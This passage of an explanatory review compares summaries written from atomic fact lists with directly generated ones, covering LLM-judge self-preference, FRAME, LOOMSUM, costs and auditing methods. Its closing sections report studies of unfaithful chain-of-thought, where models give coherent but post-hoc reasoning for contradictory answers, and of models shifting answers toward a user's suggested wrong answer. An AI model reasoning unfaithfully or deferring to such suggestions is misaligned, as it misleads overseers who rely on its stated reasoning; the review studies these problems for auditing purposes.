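Hospital discharge summaries are a more extreme case, because they describe a patient's stay and also set out what should happen next, which earlier notes may not mention. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) had two models, Llama-3.3-70B and the medically trained Med42-v2-70B, summarise 200 hospital admissions from the clinical notes. A third model split these summaries and the doctors' own into facts. It then checked whether the notes supported each fact, whether the doctor's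 summary contained each fact from the model's summary, and vice versa.

The notes supported only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts in the doctors' summaries, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% for the two models. The doctors probably scored low because they included decisions, plans and conclusions that nobody had written down earlier, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor summary. Some notes were too long for the models, but that doesn't explain the result, because support for the doctors' facts was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 cases where all the notes fitted.

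This makes the doctors' summaries a poor standard for recall. Llama's summaries contained about 8% of all the facts in the doctors' summaries, but 33% of the facts that the notes supported. For Med42, the figures were 10% and 43%. Recall of all facts was low mostly because the doctors' summaries included information that the models never received.

Dua and colleagues also calculated how much the summaries overlapped:

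overlap = M / (R + G − M)

R is the number of facts in the doctor's summary, G is the number in the model's summary, and M is the average number of matches in the two directions. Overlap averaged about 0.25 for facts that the notes supported and 0.03 for the rest. A model that did well on one measure for a particular patient did not reliably do well on the other, so a single score would hide a lot of information.

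The scoring was reasonably reliable. Five doctors agreed with 19 of 20 decisions about whether the notes supported a fact, and with 19 of 20 about whether the other summary contained it. These samples are tiny, but Claude Opus 4.6 checked 797 decisions of each kind, and its judgments matched 88.0% of the first kind and 89.5% of the second.

### Judges that favour their own model's writing

A language model may give higher scores to text that it wrote itself. Liu and colleagues measured this by having the five models that wrote the summaries also rate them, then comparing the results with and without each model's ratings of its own work. Human summaries led Claude's by 0.49 points on faithfulness when Claude's self-ratings were excluded, and by 0.26 when they were included. Since Claude was only one of five judges, it must have rated its own summaries more than a point more favourably than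 the others did, on a five-point scale. The same calculation gives about 0.3 points for Kimi. Including self-ratings left human summaries ahead of every model's on faithfulness, but changed the order in three comparisons of coherence or conciseness.

In tests on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judge models preferred their own answers even when the models' names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced this preference by only about 8%, and removing the scoring instructions did not weaken it. The preference apparently comes from the way the answers are written, whether or not the judge recognises them as its own.

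This preference sometimes extends to related models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama models favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, compared with the other judges, while a large Qwen model was 2.8% harsher on its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that favouritism is also hard to separate from a justified preference, because the related models may have written better answers.

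*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that judges favoured their own summaries more strongly when those summaries shared fewer words with human-written ones. This bias could distort a comparison between a fact pipeline and direct generation if one method's wording is further from a human writer's.

Splitting the summary into facts seems to reduce the problem. Wan and colleagues used the same Llama 2-based model to score summaries in two ways. When it gave each summary a single score, it rated GPT-3.5's summaries above human ones even where people preferred the human ones. When it checked separate facts, its scores followed people's preferences. Because the judge was not GPT-3.5, this shows less bias towards model-written text in general, but not whether splitting reduces a judge's bias towards its own text.

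Liu and colleagues ran the four checkers on GPT-5.4, which had also written some of the summaries. When the checkers used only the source as evidence, GPT-5.4's summaries scored highest among the models on four of the five datasets, by no more than 0.007. GPT-5.4 may have written slightly better summaries, but the design cannot rule out a small bias in its favour. The checkers' agreement also does not amount to four independent opinions, because GPT-5.4 could misread a passage the same way in all four.

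### Metrics that resemble the pipeline

A fact pipeline has a further advantage when the metric also uses facts. Its sentences come from short, explicit statements, so they should be easy to split and check. A directly generated summary may be just as accurate but use more complicated sentences, which the splitting model is more likely to split wrongly.

Revising a summary to satisfy a metric raises that metric's score more than it raises others. Wan and colleagues had a model revise summaries using a list of the facts that ACUEval had rejected. Compared with using feedback from GPT-4, this raised the ACUEval score by 23% but the score from G-Eval, a separate LLM judge, by only 10%. The two scales differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The G-Eval gain still suggests that the summaries improved, but the ACUEval gain probably overstates how much. The same caution applies to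 Crucible's high citation score.

The problem is worse for recall if the key facts come from the pipeline's own extractor, because the test then leaves out any fact the extractor missed. If an evaluator uses the faulty list of five library facts, which lacks the petition, a summary written from that list could cover all five and score 1.0 for recall without mentioning the petition.

For a fair comparison with direct generation, people should choose the key facts from the source before they see either summary. The models that split the summaries into facts and check them should come from a different family than the model that wrote the summaries. Evaluators should report recall and the number of claims along with precision. People should also read a sample of the summaries in full, because splitting a sentence into separate facts can remove a false "because", and the check then misses the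 error.

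## Are the summaries more faithful than those written directly?

Summaries written from a fact list are more faithful in some tests, mainly when the source is a long meeting or a financial report. With ordinary articles and papers, recent models make few unsupported statements even when they write directly, so there is little for a fact list to correct, although it may still prevent omissions. None of the comparisons below is completely fair, because language models did most of the scoring and the fact pipelines generally used more computation than direct generation.

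### FRAME's results on meetings

FRAME has the largest reported improvement. Kirstein and colleagues tested it on 50 meetings from each of two collections. QMSum contains transcripts of academic, product-design and parliamentary meetings, while language models acted out the meetings in FAME. GPT-4o carried out every step of the pipeline. For direct generation, GPT-4o received the transcript and wrote a summary of the same target length, 250 tokens, in one call. An LLM judge then rated how seriously each kind of error affected each summary, from 0 for no effect to 5. These are the median scores:

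| Type of error | QMSum, direct | QMSum, FRAME | FAME, direct | FAME, FRAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Omission | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Repetition | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Irrelevant content | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incoherence | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Poor structure | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Language errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear references | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FRAME did at least as well as direct generation in every row, and its biggest gains were in hallucination, omission and repetition. When Kirstein and colleagues read the summaries, they also found that the direct ones tended to follow the order of the meeting and keep trivia, such as somebody sharing a screen. The direct summaries were also vaguer. In one example, the direct summary reported that participants had debated the merits of an idea, while FRAME's named the professor who had suggested it.

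However, ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with human-written summaries, fell from 37.7 to 22.9 on QMSum and from 39.7 to 20.1 on FAME. Kirstein and colleagues attribute this to FRAME's thematic structure, but that can't fully explain the drop because ROUGE-1 ignores word order. FRAME must also use different words from the human writers or choose different content. Different wording would be harmless, and BERTScore, which compares meaning, rose from 81.6 to 85.7 on QMSum. But if FRAME leaves out content that people considered important, its omission score is too favourable.

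The omission score is also doubtful because it varied so little. On FAME its standard deviation was zero, which means that the judge gave every FRAME summary the same score. On QMSum it was only 0.16, but some of those meetings are several times as long as others, so a good measure of missing content should have varied more. The hallucination score varied much more on QMSum. Its median was 1, but its standard deviation was 1.75, so some FRAME summaries must have contained serious hallucinations.

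The judge and the pipeline both run on GPT models. GPT-4o wrote both sets of summaries, so a preference for its own style would not obviously favour either. The comparison is more likely to be biased because FRAME has GPT-4o check the facts and the draft for much the same faults that the judge checks for, while direct generation has no such step. The scores for direct generation also come from an earlier paper, so any difference between the two experiments would affect the comparison. People rated FRAME's personalised summaries, but this main comparison has only automatic scores.

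### Which parts of FRAME help?

FRAME's results could come from splitting the work into steps, from checking and correcting, or from using more computation. Kirstein and colleagues tested the first two by removing or merging parts of the pipeline.

Checking the facts made no measurable difference, as described earlier. The final review of the draft also seemed to matter little. In a test on ten summaries, removing it raised the median incoherence score from 3 to 3.5 and left the other medians unchanged. The review mainly shortened drafts that were too long. However, the paper gives identical figures elsewhere, including the standard deviations, for FRAME running on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one of the two sets is almost certainly a copying mistake, so neither is safe to rely on.

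Merging steps had a much larger effect:

| Version, all with GPT-4o | Hallucination | Omission | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAME with separate steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extraction and scoring merged | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Scoring and outlining merged | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| All steps in a single prompt | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Direct generation | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Kirstein and colleagues conclude that a model strays from the source when it extracts and evaluates facts at the same time. The results only partly support this. The single prompt also asks the model to do both at once, but it led to far fewer hallucinations than merging just two steps. It also did better than direct generation on hallucination, though worse on omission.

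It is safer to conclude that the details of a pipeline matter a great deal. Both versions that merged two steps still made a fact list, but they scored worse than direct generation on hallucination and omission. So did the version with molecular facts, which lack context from the rest of the meeting. It is therefore worth comparing a fact pipeline with direct generation before assuming that it helps.

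Repeated correction of a directly written summary did not match FRAME either. Kirstein and colleagues compared FRAME with an earlier method of theirs in which several GPT-4o agents look for errors and the model then revises the summary:

| Method | Hallucination | Omission | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of revision | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Two rounds | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Three rounds | 3 | 2 | 0 |
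| FRAME | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three rounds of revision cost about $0.30 per summary, compared with about $0.20 for FRAME, so FRAME's advantage here did not come from spending more. Revision gradually restored missing content and removed repetition, but after three rounds the hallucination score had only returned to 3, the same as for direct generation. Together with the results for the merged versions, this suggests that FRAME benefits more from its separate steps than from correcting its output.

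### Weaker models and other kinds of text

Kirstein and colleagues also ran FRAME on two small open models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the median hallucination score fell from 5 to 2.5 and the median omission score from 4 to 2. With Gemma 3 4B, hallucination fell from 4 to 2.5 and omission from 4 to 2. Llama with FRAME scored slightly better on hallucination than GPT-4o writing directly, and cost roughly half as much, at about $0.03 per summary. If this result holds up, a fact list could be a cheap substitute for a stronger model. But seven of the eight standard deviations for Llama are 1.64, which may be another mistake in the paper.

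The type of source matters more than the size of the model. Kirstein and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise news articles, scientific papers and patents, both directly and with FRAME. They also turned medical papers into simulated meetings:

| Source | Hallucination, direct | Hallucination, FRAME | Omission, direct | Omission, FRAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Scientific papers | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
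| Patents | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated meetings about medical papers | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

FRAME could hardly reduce hallucinations in the written documents, because direct generation had produced almost none that the judge rated as serious. It did reduce omissions there, though the same doubts apply about how well the judge measures them. Hallucination was a real problem only in the simulated meetings. People in a conversation interrupt one another and change their minds, which gives a model more to misunderstand than a well-edited article does.

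A study of a different method also shows how little room there is to make summaries of scientific papers more faithful. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a short running summary of a long text without a fact list. As a baseline, they only prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. Gemini read scientific papers 500 tokens at a time and updated a summary of at most 500 tokens after each part. GPT-4.1 then split the final summaries into claims and judged that the papers supported 98.0% of them and that 0.5% were made up or distorted.

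The same model did worse on conversations between users and a chatbot. Only 84.4% of its claims had support, and 11.0% were made up or distorted. Part of the difference comes from the task, since these summaries had to describe the user's goals, preferences and mood, which people often leave unstated. Still, FRAME's results also showed few errors for papers and many more for conversations.

Training improved the summaries of papers mostly by fitting more supported claims into them. The average rose from 33 to 54 within the same 500-token limit, while the share of claims that were supported stayed at about 98%. Summaries of papers therefore have much more room to improve in completeness than in faithfulness, and a fact list is only one way to make them more complete.

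### Financial reports

Financial reports separate figures from explanations. A table may give a company's revenue for two years, while the reason for the change appears many pages away. A summary can then pair a correct figure with a genuine explanation that does not apply to it, like the false "because" in the library draft.

In *LOOMSUM*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline to prevent this. It extracts atomic facts from the text and the tables, links each figure to the passage that explains it, and plans the summary. A model then writes the summary from the plan, guided by a few example summaries, without seeing the report. For direct generation, the model received the whole report, including the tables, in one call. Both methods used GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025.

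In one example, a company no longer needed $10.8 million it had set aside for bad loans, which raised its net interest income from $51.4 million to $62.2 million. The direct summary mentioned the $10.8 million but attributed it to loans performing better than expected, a reason that does not appear in the passages shown with the example. LOOMSUM's summary connected all three figures correctly.

To score the summaries, Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini split them into claims and rate each claim against the source. If a claim combined a figure with an explanation, the model rated the figure, the explanation and the link between them, and the lowest of the three counted. The average of the claim ratings gives a score out of 100. The test covered more than 10,000 English summaries, divided between reports on revenue and profit and reports on cash and debt. The sources averaged about 35,000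 tokens.

The full pipeline scored higher than direct generation on both sets, but a plain list of facts scored much lower:

| Version | Revenue and profit | Cash and debt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Fact list alone | about 56 | about 59 |
| Fact list with links | 62.9 | 65.7 |
| Fact list with links and a plan | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| Full LOOMSUM, with examples added | 71.4 | 79.4 |

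The plain list scored more than ten points below direct generation on both sets. Extracting facts separately breaks the connections between them, so the writing model has to infer how they fit together. Adding links recovered about seven points, but even with links and a plan, the pipeline was slightly behind direct generation on revenue and profit. These results support the advice to store causes, conditions and contrasts in the facts themselves.

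The examples explain part of the full pipeline's lead, since direct generation did not have them in the main comparison. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same examples to the other methods, direct generation improved by only about a point, which left it roughly 2 points behind LOOMSUM on revenue and profit and 9 behind on cash and debt. A simpler method searched the report for relevant passages and table rows and wrote from those. With the same examples, it trailed LOOMSUM by 1 point on revenue and profit and 2 on cash and debt. Much of LOOMSUM's advantage may therefore come from narrowing down a very long source, which does not require atomic facts.

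The choice of metric also matters, because the researchers designed theirs to detect the kind of error that LOOMSUM is meant to prevent. On AlignScore, an older automatic measure of whether a source supports a text, direct generation scored slightly higher on both sets (92.7 to 90.3 and 79.2 to 78.7). On SummaC, another such measure, LOOMSUM scored higher on both (86.5 to 85.9 and 70.5 to 64.3). These older measures are poor at detecting false links. In a check with three annotators, the part of the new metric that rates links agreed with the annotators' judgments much better than AlignScore or SummaC did. LOOMSUM therefore seems likely to prevent some false links, but there is little evidence that it makes summaries more faithful in other ways.

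LOOMSUM also covered slightly more of the content in the human-written summaries. On revenue and profit, coverage rose from 14.7% to 17.8%, but LOOMSUM's summaries were more than twice as long (562 tokens versus 251). On cash and debt, where the lengths were closer, coverage rose only from 17.8% to 18.0%.

Zhou and colleagues ran a third test on Chinese financial texts, which averaged only about 1,700 tokens. LOOMSUM scored 63.7 for faithfulness, compared with 58.5 for direct generation. TextRank, a 2004 method that copies important sentences from the source, scored highest at 66.4.

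### Reasoning models and more elaborate prompts

A developer could also try to improve direct generation without making a fact list, by prompting the model to work in stages or by using a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) tested both approaches on 100 documents from each of eight datasets, including news, dialogues, scientific papers and novels.

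They compared a plain prompt for GPT-4.1 with eight more elaborate strategies. In these, the model did one of the following:

- thought step by step about people, dates and events before writing
- extracted important sentences first
- wrote questions about the document and answered them
- cited source sentences in the summary
- summarised each section before the whole
- made a plan
- revised a draft after criticism
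- wrote several drafts and chose the best

They also gave the plain prompt to three reasoning models: o1, o3 and GPT-5.

None of the eight strategies uses a list of atomic facts. The closest are extracting sentences and answering questions, but in both the writing model still has the source. The study therefore tests the effect of adding intermediate steps to direct generation, and provides little evidence about writing from facts alone.

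Two doctoral students rated the summaries from five of the methods on three datasets, using a scale from 1 to 5:

| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| GPT-4.1, best of several drafts | 4.27 | 3.72 | 4.20 |
| GPT-4.1, sections summarised first | 4.22 | 3.83 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1, sentences extracted first | 3.98 | 2.77 | 4.42 |
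| GPT-5, plain prompt | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 |

Extracting sentences first made the summaries less faithful and much less complete. When summarising instructions for cutting vegetables into thin sticks, for example, the model that worked from extracted sentences left out the final cut, although it could have found that step in the source. The same could happen in facts-plus-source writing, because a model that receives a selection may treat it as complete. The method that summarised sections first lost a condition, just as the faulty library list lost the donor. The source recommends lengths of two to three inches for vegetables that will be cooked, but the summary applied this to all vegetables.

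GPT-5 scored highest for faithfulness and completeness with only the plain prompt. Its advantage in completeness was large, but its summaries were also longer, averaging 36% of the source's length compared with 29% for GPT-4.1. Its advantage in faithfulness was a modest 0.2 points. GPT-5 is also a newer model than GPT-4.1, so reasoning may not explain its higher scores.

The automatic scores give a similar ranking, but some of them look wrong. On AlignScore, the plain prompt averaged 72.2, the eight strategies between 60.0 and 67.3, and GPT-5 72.9. On one set of news articles, however, GPT-4.1 scored 83 with the plain prompt, 9 when it revised its draft and 6 when it chose among several drafts. A technical fault seems more likely than such a large drop in faithfulness. The human raters, who worked with other datasets, saw almost no difference in faithfulness between choosing among drafts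 and the plain prompt. The scores for step-by-step thinking are also identical in two experiments that should have produced different results.

The differences in SummaC scores were smaller and more believable. The plain prompt averaged 34.1, the eight strategies between 29.5 and 33.8, and GPT-5 34.5. Revising the draft brought the summaries slightly closer to human-written ones, raising the average ROUGE score from 19.2 to 19.8, but the revised summaries scored only 31.7 on SummaC. This agrees with earlier evidence that general revision can improve a text without making it more accurate.

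More reasoning did not reliably help either. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning effort, its faithfulness scores fell on all three datasets they tried, while its summaries stayed about as similar to human-written ones. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with no reasoning, with 256 reasoning tokens and with 1,024. Its AlignScore was highest with 256 tokens on all three datasets, but its SummaC scores showed no consistent pattern.

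None of these studies compares a reasoning model that writes directly with a fact pipeline built on the same model at the same reasoning effort. Zhou and colleagues set GPT-5-nano to its minimum effort for both methods. More effort might have helped direct generation find the connections that LOOMSUM stored explicitly, but Yuan and Zhang's results make this far from certain.

### Answers and reports from several documents

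Nugget pipelines, which write from many retrieved passages, offer some related evidence, although the tests mostly measure completeness. In GINGER's case, the comparison with direct generation depends on how much material each method received. Łajewska and Balog used 301 questions and measured what share of the essential points each answer contained, averaging the verdicts of three LLM judges from different companies:

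| Method | Passages | Length limit | Essential points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 5 | 3 sentences | 44.2% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt with an example | 5 | 3 sentences | 42.8% |
| GINGER | 5 | 3 sentences | 37.7% |
| GINGER without rephrasing | 10 | 400 words | 50.2% |
| GINGER without rephrasing | 20 | 400 words | 56.8% |

Łajewska and Balog conclude that GINGER outperforms direct generation, but only the versions with more passages and a higher length limit did so. With the same five passages and the same length limit, GINGER covered less than direct generation. The test did not include GPT-4 writing 400 words directly from 20 passages, so it cannot show whether nuggets helped with the larger amount of material. GINGER with 20 passages beat strong systems from other teams in an official evaluation, which shows that it is competitive but not that the nuggets are the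 reason.

They also replaced GINGER's methods for grouping and ranking nuggets with simpler ones. Coverage stayed between 52.1% and 56.8%, and they infer that working with nuggets matters more than the particular components. But they didn't test a version without nuggets on the same 20 passages, which they would need to establish this.

Dietz and colleagues compared Crucible with GINGER and other multi-step systems, but not with a single model call. With both systems running Llama 3.3 70B, Crucible's reports covered 58.4% of the important points and GINGER's covered 16.7%. GINGER was designed for a different task, and Crucible's developers warn that working closely with the people who ran the evaluation, as they did, can distort results. Even so, the gap is another sign that two pipelines built on nuggets can perform very differently.

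A simpler system that lists extracted text as bullet points covered 50.8% of the important points. Its citations supported their sentences 83.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for Crucible without its checking step. Staying close to the original wording worked well here, as it did with the Chinese financial texts.

The tests of uMedSum and Attribute First described earlier do not help answer this question, because neither compared the system's summaries with ones the same model wrote directly.

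### The cost of the extra steps

The main results and their costs are as follows:

| Comparison | Writing model | Judge | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAME with direct generation | GPT-4o | A GPT model | Hallucination fell from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 1, and omission did the same | $0.21 per meeting, compared with $0.06 |
| LOOMSUM with direct generation | GPT-5-nano | o3-mini | Faithfulness rose by 3, 10 and 5 points out of 100 | About $0.01 per document; no figure for direct generation |
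| Extracting sentences first with a plain prompt | GPT-4.1 | Two doctoral students | Faithfulness fell from 4.22 to 3.98 out of 5 | Two calls instead of one |
| GINGER with direct generation, five passages each | GPT-4 | Three language models | Coverage fell from 44.2% to 37.7% | Several calls instead of one; no price given |
| Crucible with GINGER | Llama 3.3 70B | A language model, using points that people had listed | Coverage was 58.4%, compared with 16.7% | No figures |

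For each meeting, FRAME uses about 72,000 input tokens and 11,700 output tokens, while direct generation uses 23,700 and 233. At the token prices quoted in the paper, FRAME would cost more than four times as much, so the listed totals, which imply three and a half times, probably understate the difference. FRAME also takes 225 seconds per meeting instead of 5, though leaving out the fact check would save about a minute. Guan's CAMS costs about eight times as much as a direct call.

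None of these studies gave direct generation the same computing budget as the fact pipeline. Zhou and colleagues matched the model, its settings and, in one test, the examples, but LOOMSUM still made more model calls. Łajewska and Balog matched the passages and the length for one version of GINGER. The comparison between FRAME and three rounds of revision comes closest, because revision had a larger budget than FRAME and still did worse. But revision can introduce errors, so it may not be the best use of extra computation.

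In a better test, the model would write several summaries directly and choose the best, at the same total cost as the pipeline. Yuan and Zhang's results suggest that this would not help much, because choosing among drafts raised faithfulness only from 4.22 to 4.27. However, their documents were not meetings, and GPT-4.1 already made few errors on them. On a difficult transcript, the drafts would probably differ more, so choosing among them could help more.

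All these tests used writing models from 2025 or earlier, even those in LOOMSUM, which appeared in September 2026. Stronger models should make fewer errors when they write directly, so a fact list would have less room to help. But they should also extract facts more accurately, which would improve the pipelines too.

A few extra cents and minutes hardly matter for a single contract or board meeting, but they matter more for live meetings or for a company that summarises millions of documents. For such a company, direct generation with a good model is the sensible starting point, and it could reserve fact lists for long or confusing sources. Checking a summary can cost more than producing it. On reports about revenue and profit, Zhou and colleagues spent $0.35 to score a summary claim by claim, more than 20 times what they spent to produce it.

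## What can an auditor learn from the fact list?

A fact list that doesn't make a summary more faithful could still be worth making if it helps an auditor check the summary. The auditor may be a lawyer who has to rely on the summary or a developer testing the system. A fact pipeline that keeps full records provides both the complete list and the facts selected from it, which splits the comparison of the summary with the source into three smaller comparisons.

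### Three links between the source and the summary

Each step of the pipeline is a link that can fail while the other two look perfect. Here is how that could happen with the library item:

| Link | What the auditor compares | Possible error | Why the other comparisons miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to list | The full list with the news item | Nobody extracted the petition | The selection and the summary both agree with the list |
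| List to selection | The selected facts with the full list | The system dropped the librarian's objection | Every selected fact is true, and the summary reports it correctly |
| Selection to summary | The summary with the selected facts | The writer added "because" between the vote and Ray's estimate | The list and the selection contain only true facts |

The first comparison, between the fact list and the source, takes longest because it is the only one that requires reading the source, so a busy auditor may skip it. An auditor who does can miss errors in the list, because the summary may repeat them and still match the list perfectly.

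Small losses at each link also add up. Suppose that 100 facts in a source belong in the summary. The system extracts 95% of them, selects 90% of those it extracted, and states 98% of the selected facts correctly. The share that arrives intact is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

Of the 16 facts lost, 5 never reach the list, 9 or 10 drop out during selection, and about 2 appear in the summary with mistakes. An auditor who compares the summary only with the selected facts will find 98% of them stated correctly and miss the other losses. These rates are only an illustration. If coverage were 87.6%, as Wang and colleagues measured on Wikipedia articles, rather than 95%, the share of facts stated correctly in the summary would be 77%.

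Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate applies to what the previous step produced. A developer who tests selection on a perfect list written by hand may get a rate that does not hold for the lists the system produces.

### How many facts to check

If a list is too long to check in full, the auditor can check a random sample. Finding no errors in 60 randomly chosen facts does not mean that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 60 facts is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is given by

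(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

If an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen facts and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of facts checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 facts with no errors.

This calculation suits a developer who samples from thousands of facts across many documents. Checking 60 facts from a single list of 100 gives a stronger result, because only 40 remain unchecked. If the list had four errors, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them only about 2% of the time.

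The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only half of them, the limit rises to about 10%. The sample is drawn from the list, so it cannot reveal omissions. To estimate those, the auditor has to sample passages from the source and check whether their important content is on the list.

### What FRAME's records show

FRAME records some links much better than others. An auditor has to search the transcript to check the first link. Selection is easier to follow because the relevance scores show exactly which facts fell below the cut-off.

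However, the scores do not explain every missing fact. Kirstein and colleagues report that FRAME keeps about 40% of its facts, or roughly 41 of the average 103, but a typical summary covers only about 21. The system must lose the other 20 or so when it merges overlapping facts or writes the text, so an auditor would also need a record of those steps.

An auditor also can't tell from a score of 5 why a fact received it. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' direct ratings of how important questions about a text are with the importance implied by what the models include in their summaries. The consistency of the direct ratings over five runs varied considerably. Both measures agreed only weakly to moderately with people's views of what was important, though the direct ratings came closer. This gives some support to scoring facts explicitly,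 as FRAME does, but an auditor should check the rejected facts rather than assume that a low score means a fact is unimportant.

The model's answers in FRAME's optional SCOPE step look more like reasons for the selection, but they are reasons only if they influenced it.

### A true list can be the wrong explanation

A system can show accurate steps that did not determine its output, so a correct fact list does not guarantee explanation faithfulness. Suppose a model returns a fact list and a summary of the library item in a single response. All six facts may be correct, and the summary may match them, but the model might have written the same summary without the list.

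This matters most when the auditor finds a mistake and wants to fix its cause. If the writer took the closure date from the source, correcting the date in the list will not correct the summary. A developer could spend weeks improving the extraction step to remove errors that come from elsewhere.

Language models sometimes write plausible reasoning that does not explain their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports tests in which models were asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both and supported each answer with a coherent argument. The preliminary explanation is that the models leaned towards one answer and then found reasons for it.

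The rate reached 13% for one production model but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode on. The low rates are encouraging, though they cover only one kind of unfaithful reasoning. The problem applies most directly to systems that produce the facts and the summary in the same response, and facts-only writing is much less prone to it.

### Changing the list to see whether the summary follows

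An auditor who can rerun the system can test whether the writer uses the list. They can delete a fact, such as the 7-2 vote count, or change it to 6-3, and check whether the new summary reflects the edit. They can also generate one summary from the facts alone and another from the facts and the source, and compare the two.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the vote count | The count disappears | The list influenced whether the writer included it |
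| Delete the vote count | The count remains | The writer found it in the source, in another fact or in its own knowledge |
| Change 7-2 to 6-3 | The summary gives 6-3 | The writer took the count from the list |
| Change 7-2 to 6-3 | The summary gives 7-2 | The writer used the source or its own knowledge for the count |
| Add the source | New details appear that are not in the list | The writer took them from the source or its own knowledge |
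| Add the source | The content stays the same | The source added nothing visible, though the writer may still have used it |

A single run is not enough for any of these tests, because a model can write different summaries from the same input. The auditor should generate several summaries from the original list and several from the altered one. If the count appears in only half of the original summaries, its absence from one summary of the altered list is weak evidence that the alteration caused the omission.

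The auditor also has to change every fact that contains the detail. The donor condition is in both fact 1 and fact 3 of the library list, so if the auditor deleted it from only one, the writer could still take it from the other. Ray's £180,000 appears in facts 4 and 5. Changing it in only one would make the list contradict itself, and the result would depend on how the writer handles contradictions.

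Of the first two tests, altering a fact usually gives clearer evidence than deleting one. A missing count could mean that the writer simply chose other details, but the false count of 6-3 could hardly have come from anywhere except the list. A summary that gives the correct count is harder to interpret. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models are mostly robust to interference with their written reasoning, although it affects how efficiently they reason. A writer with access to the source might likewise notice that the false count conflicts with it and restore the right number, in which case the writer would have used the list even though the false count doesn't appear in the summary.

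Auditing and accuracy can conflict. A writer that always follows the list is easy to audit, but it will repeat every extraction error. A writer that corrects those errors from the source may produce a better summary, but the list is then a less reliable record of where the summary's contents came from. A sensible compromise is for the writer to report any mismatch between the list and the source and send the fact back for correction, so that the list and the summary still agree.

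None of these tests can show that a fact is true. A summary that follows the false 6-3 count is faithful to the list but not to the source. Testing one fact also can't establish how the writer treated the others, especially in facts-plus-source writing, where the writer may rely on the list for numbers and the source for explanations.

### Tampering with reasoning in question answering

Anthropic's 2023 study, *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, used similar tests on answers to multiple-choice questions. One question was whether Scooby Doo, a cartoon dog, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The study compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which the model works through the problem and then answers, with two ways of splitting the question into subquestions, such as what kind of animal Scooby Doo is and how big an average pouch is.

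In the first version, the model wrote and answered all the subquestions in one continuous response. In the second, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context without access to the original question. A final call then received the original question and the answers. This version resembles a fact pipeline in which the writer has only the list, although the final call can also use information from the model's training.

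The researchers tested whether the model depended on its stated reasoning in three ways:

- They cut the reasoning short after each step and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first step, it probably did not need the rest.
- They added a mistake to one step, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and checked whether the final answer changed.
- They introduced a bias that the reasoning did not mention. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was A.

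These are the results for 1,200 questions from four tests:

| Measure | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one response | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a bias | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
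| Change in accuracy when the example answers were always A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Higher numbers in the second and third rows mean the model relied more on its reasoning. In the last two rows, a smaller fall means the unstated bias had less influence. The researchers attribute the slight gain in the last row to noise.

Using separate contexts gave the best overall result and did more to keep out unstated influences than organising the reasoning into pieces. Writing subquestions in one response made the model much more sensitive to added mistakes, but it hardly changed the effect of cutting the reasoning short and made the model more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion. This is a reason to be wary of prompts that ask for a fact list and a summary together.

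The same principle could protect a summary from a slanted request. If a user asks for a summary of the library item and adds that closure is obviously sensible, keeping that remark out of the extractor's prompt prevents it from biasing the extraction towards Ray's estimate. The remark could still bias the writer. Similarly, the final call in factored decomposition still included the user's suggestion, which probably explains why accuracy fell by 9.2 points even with separate contexts.

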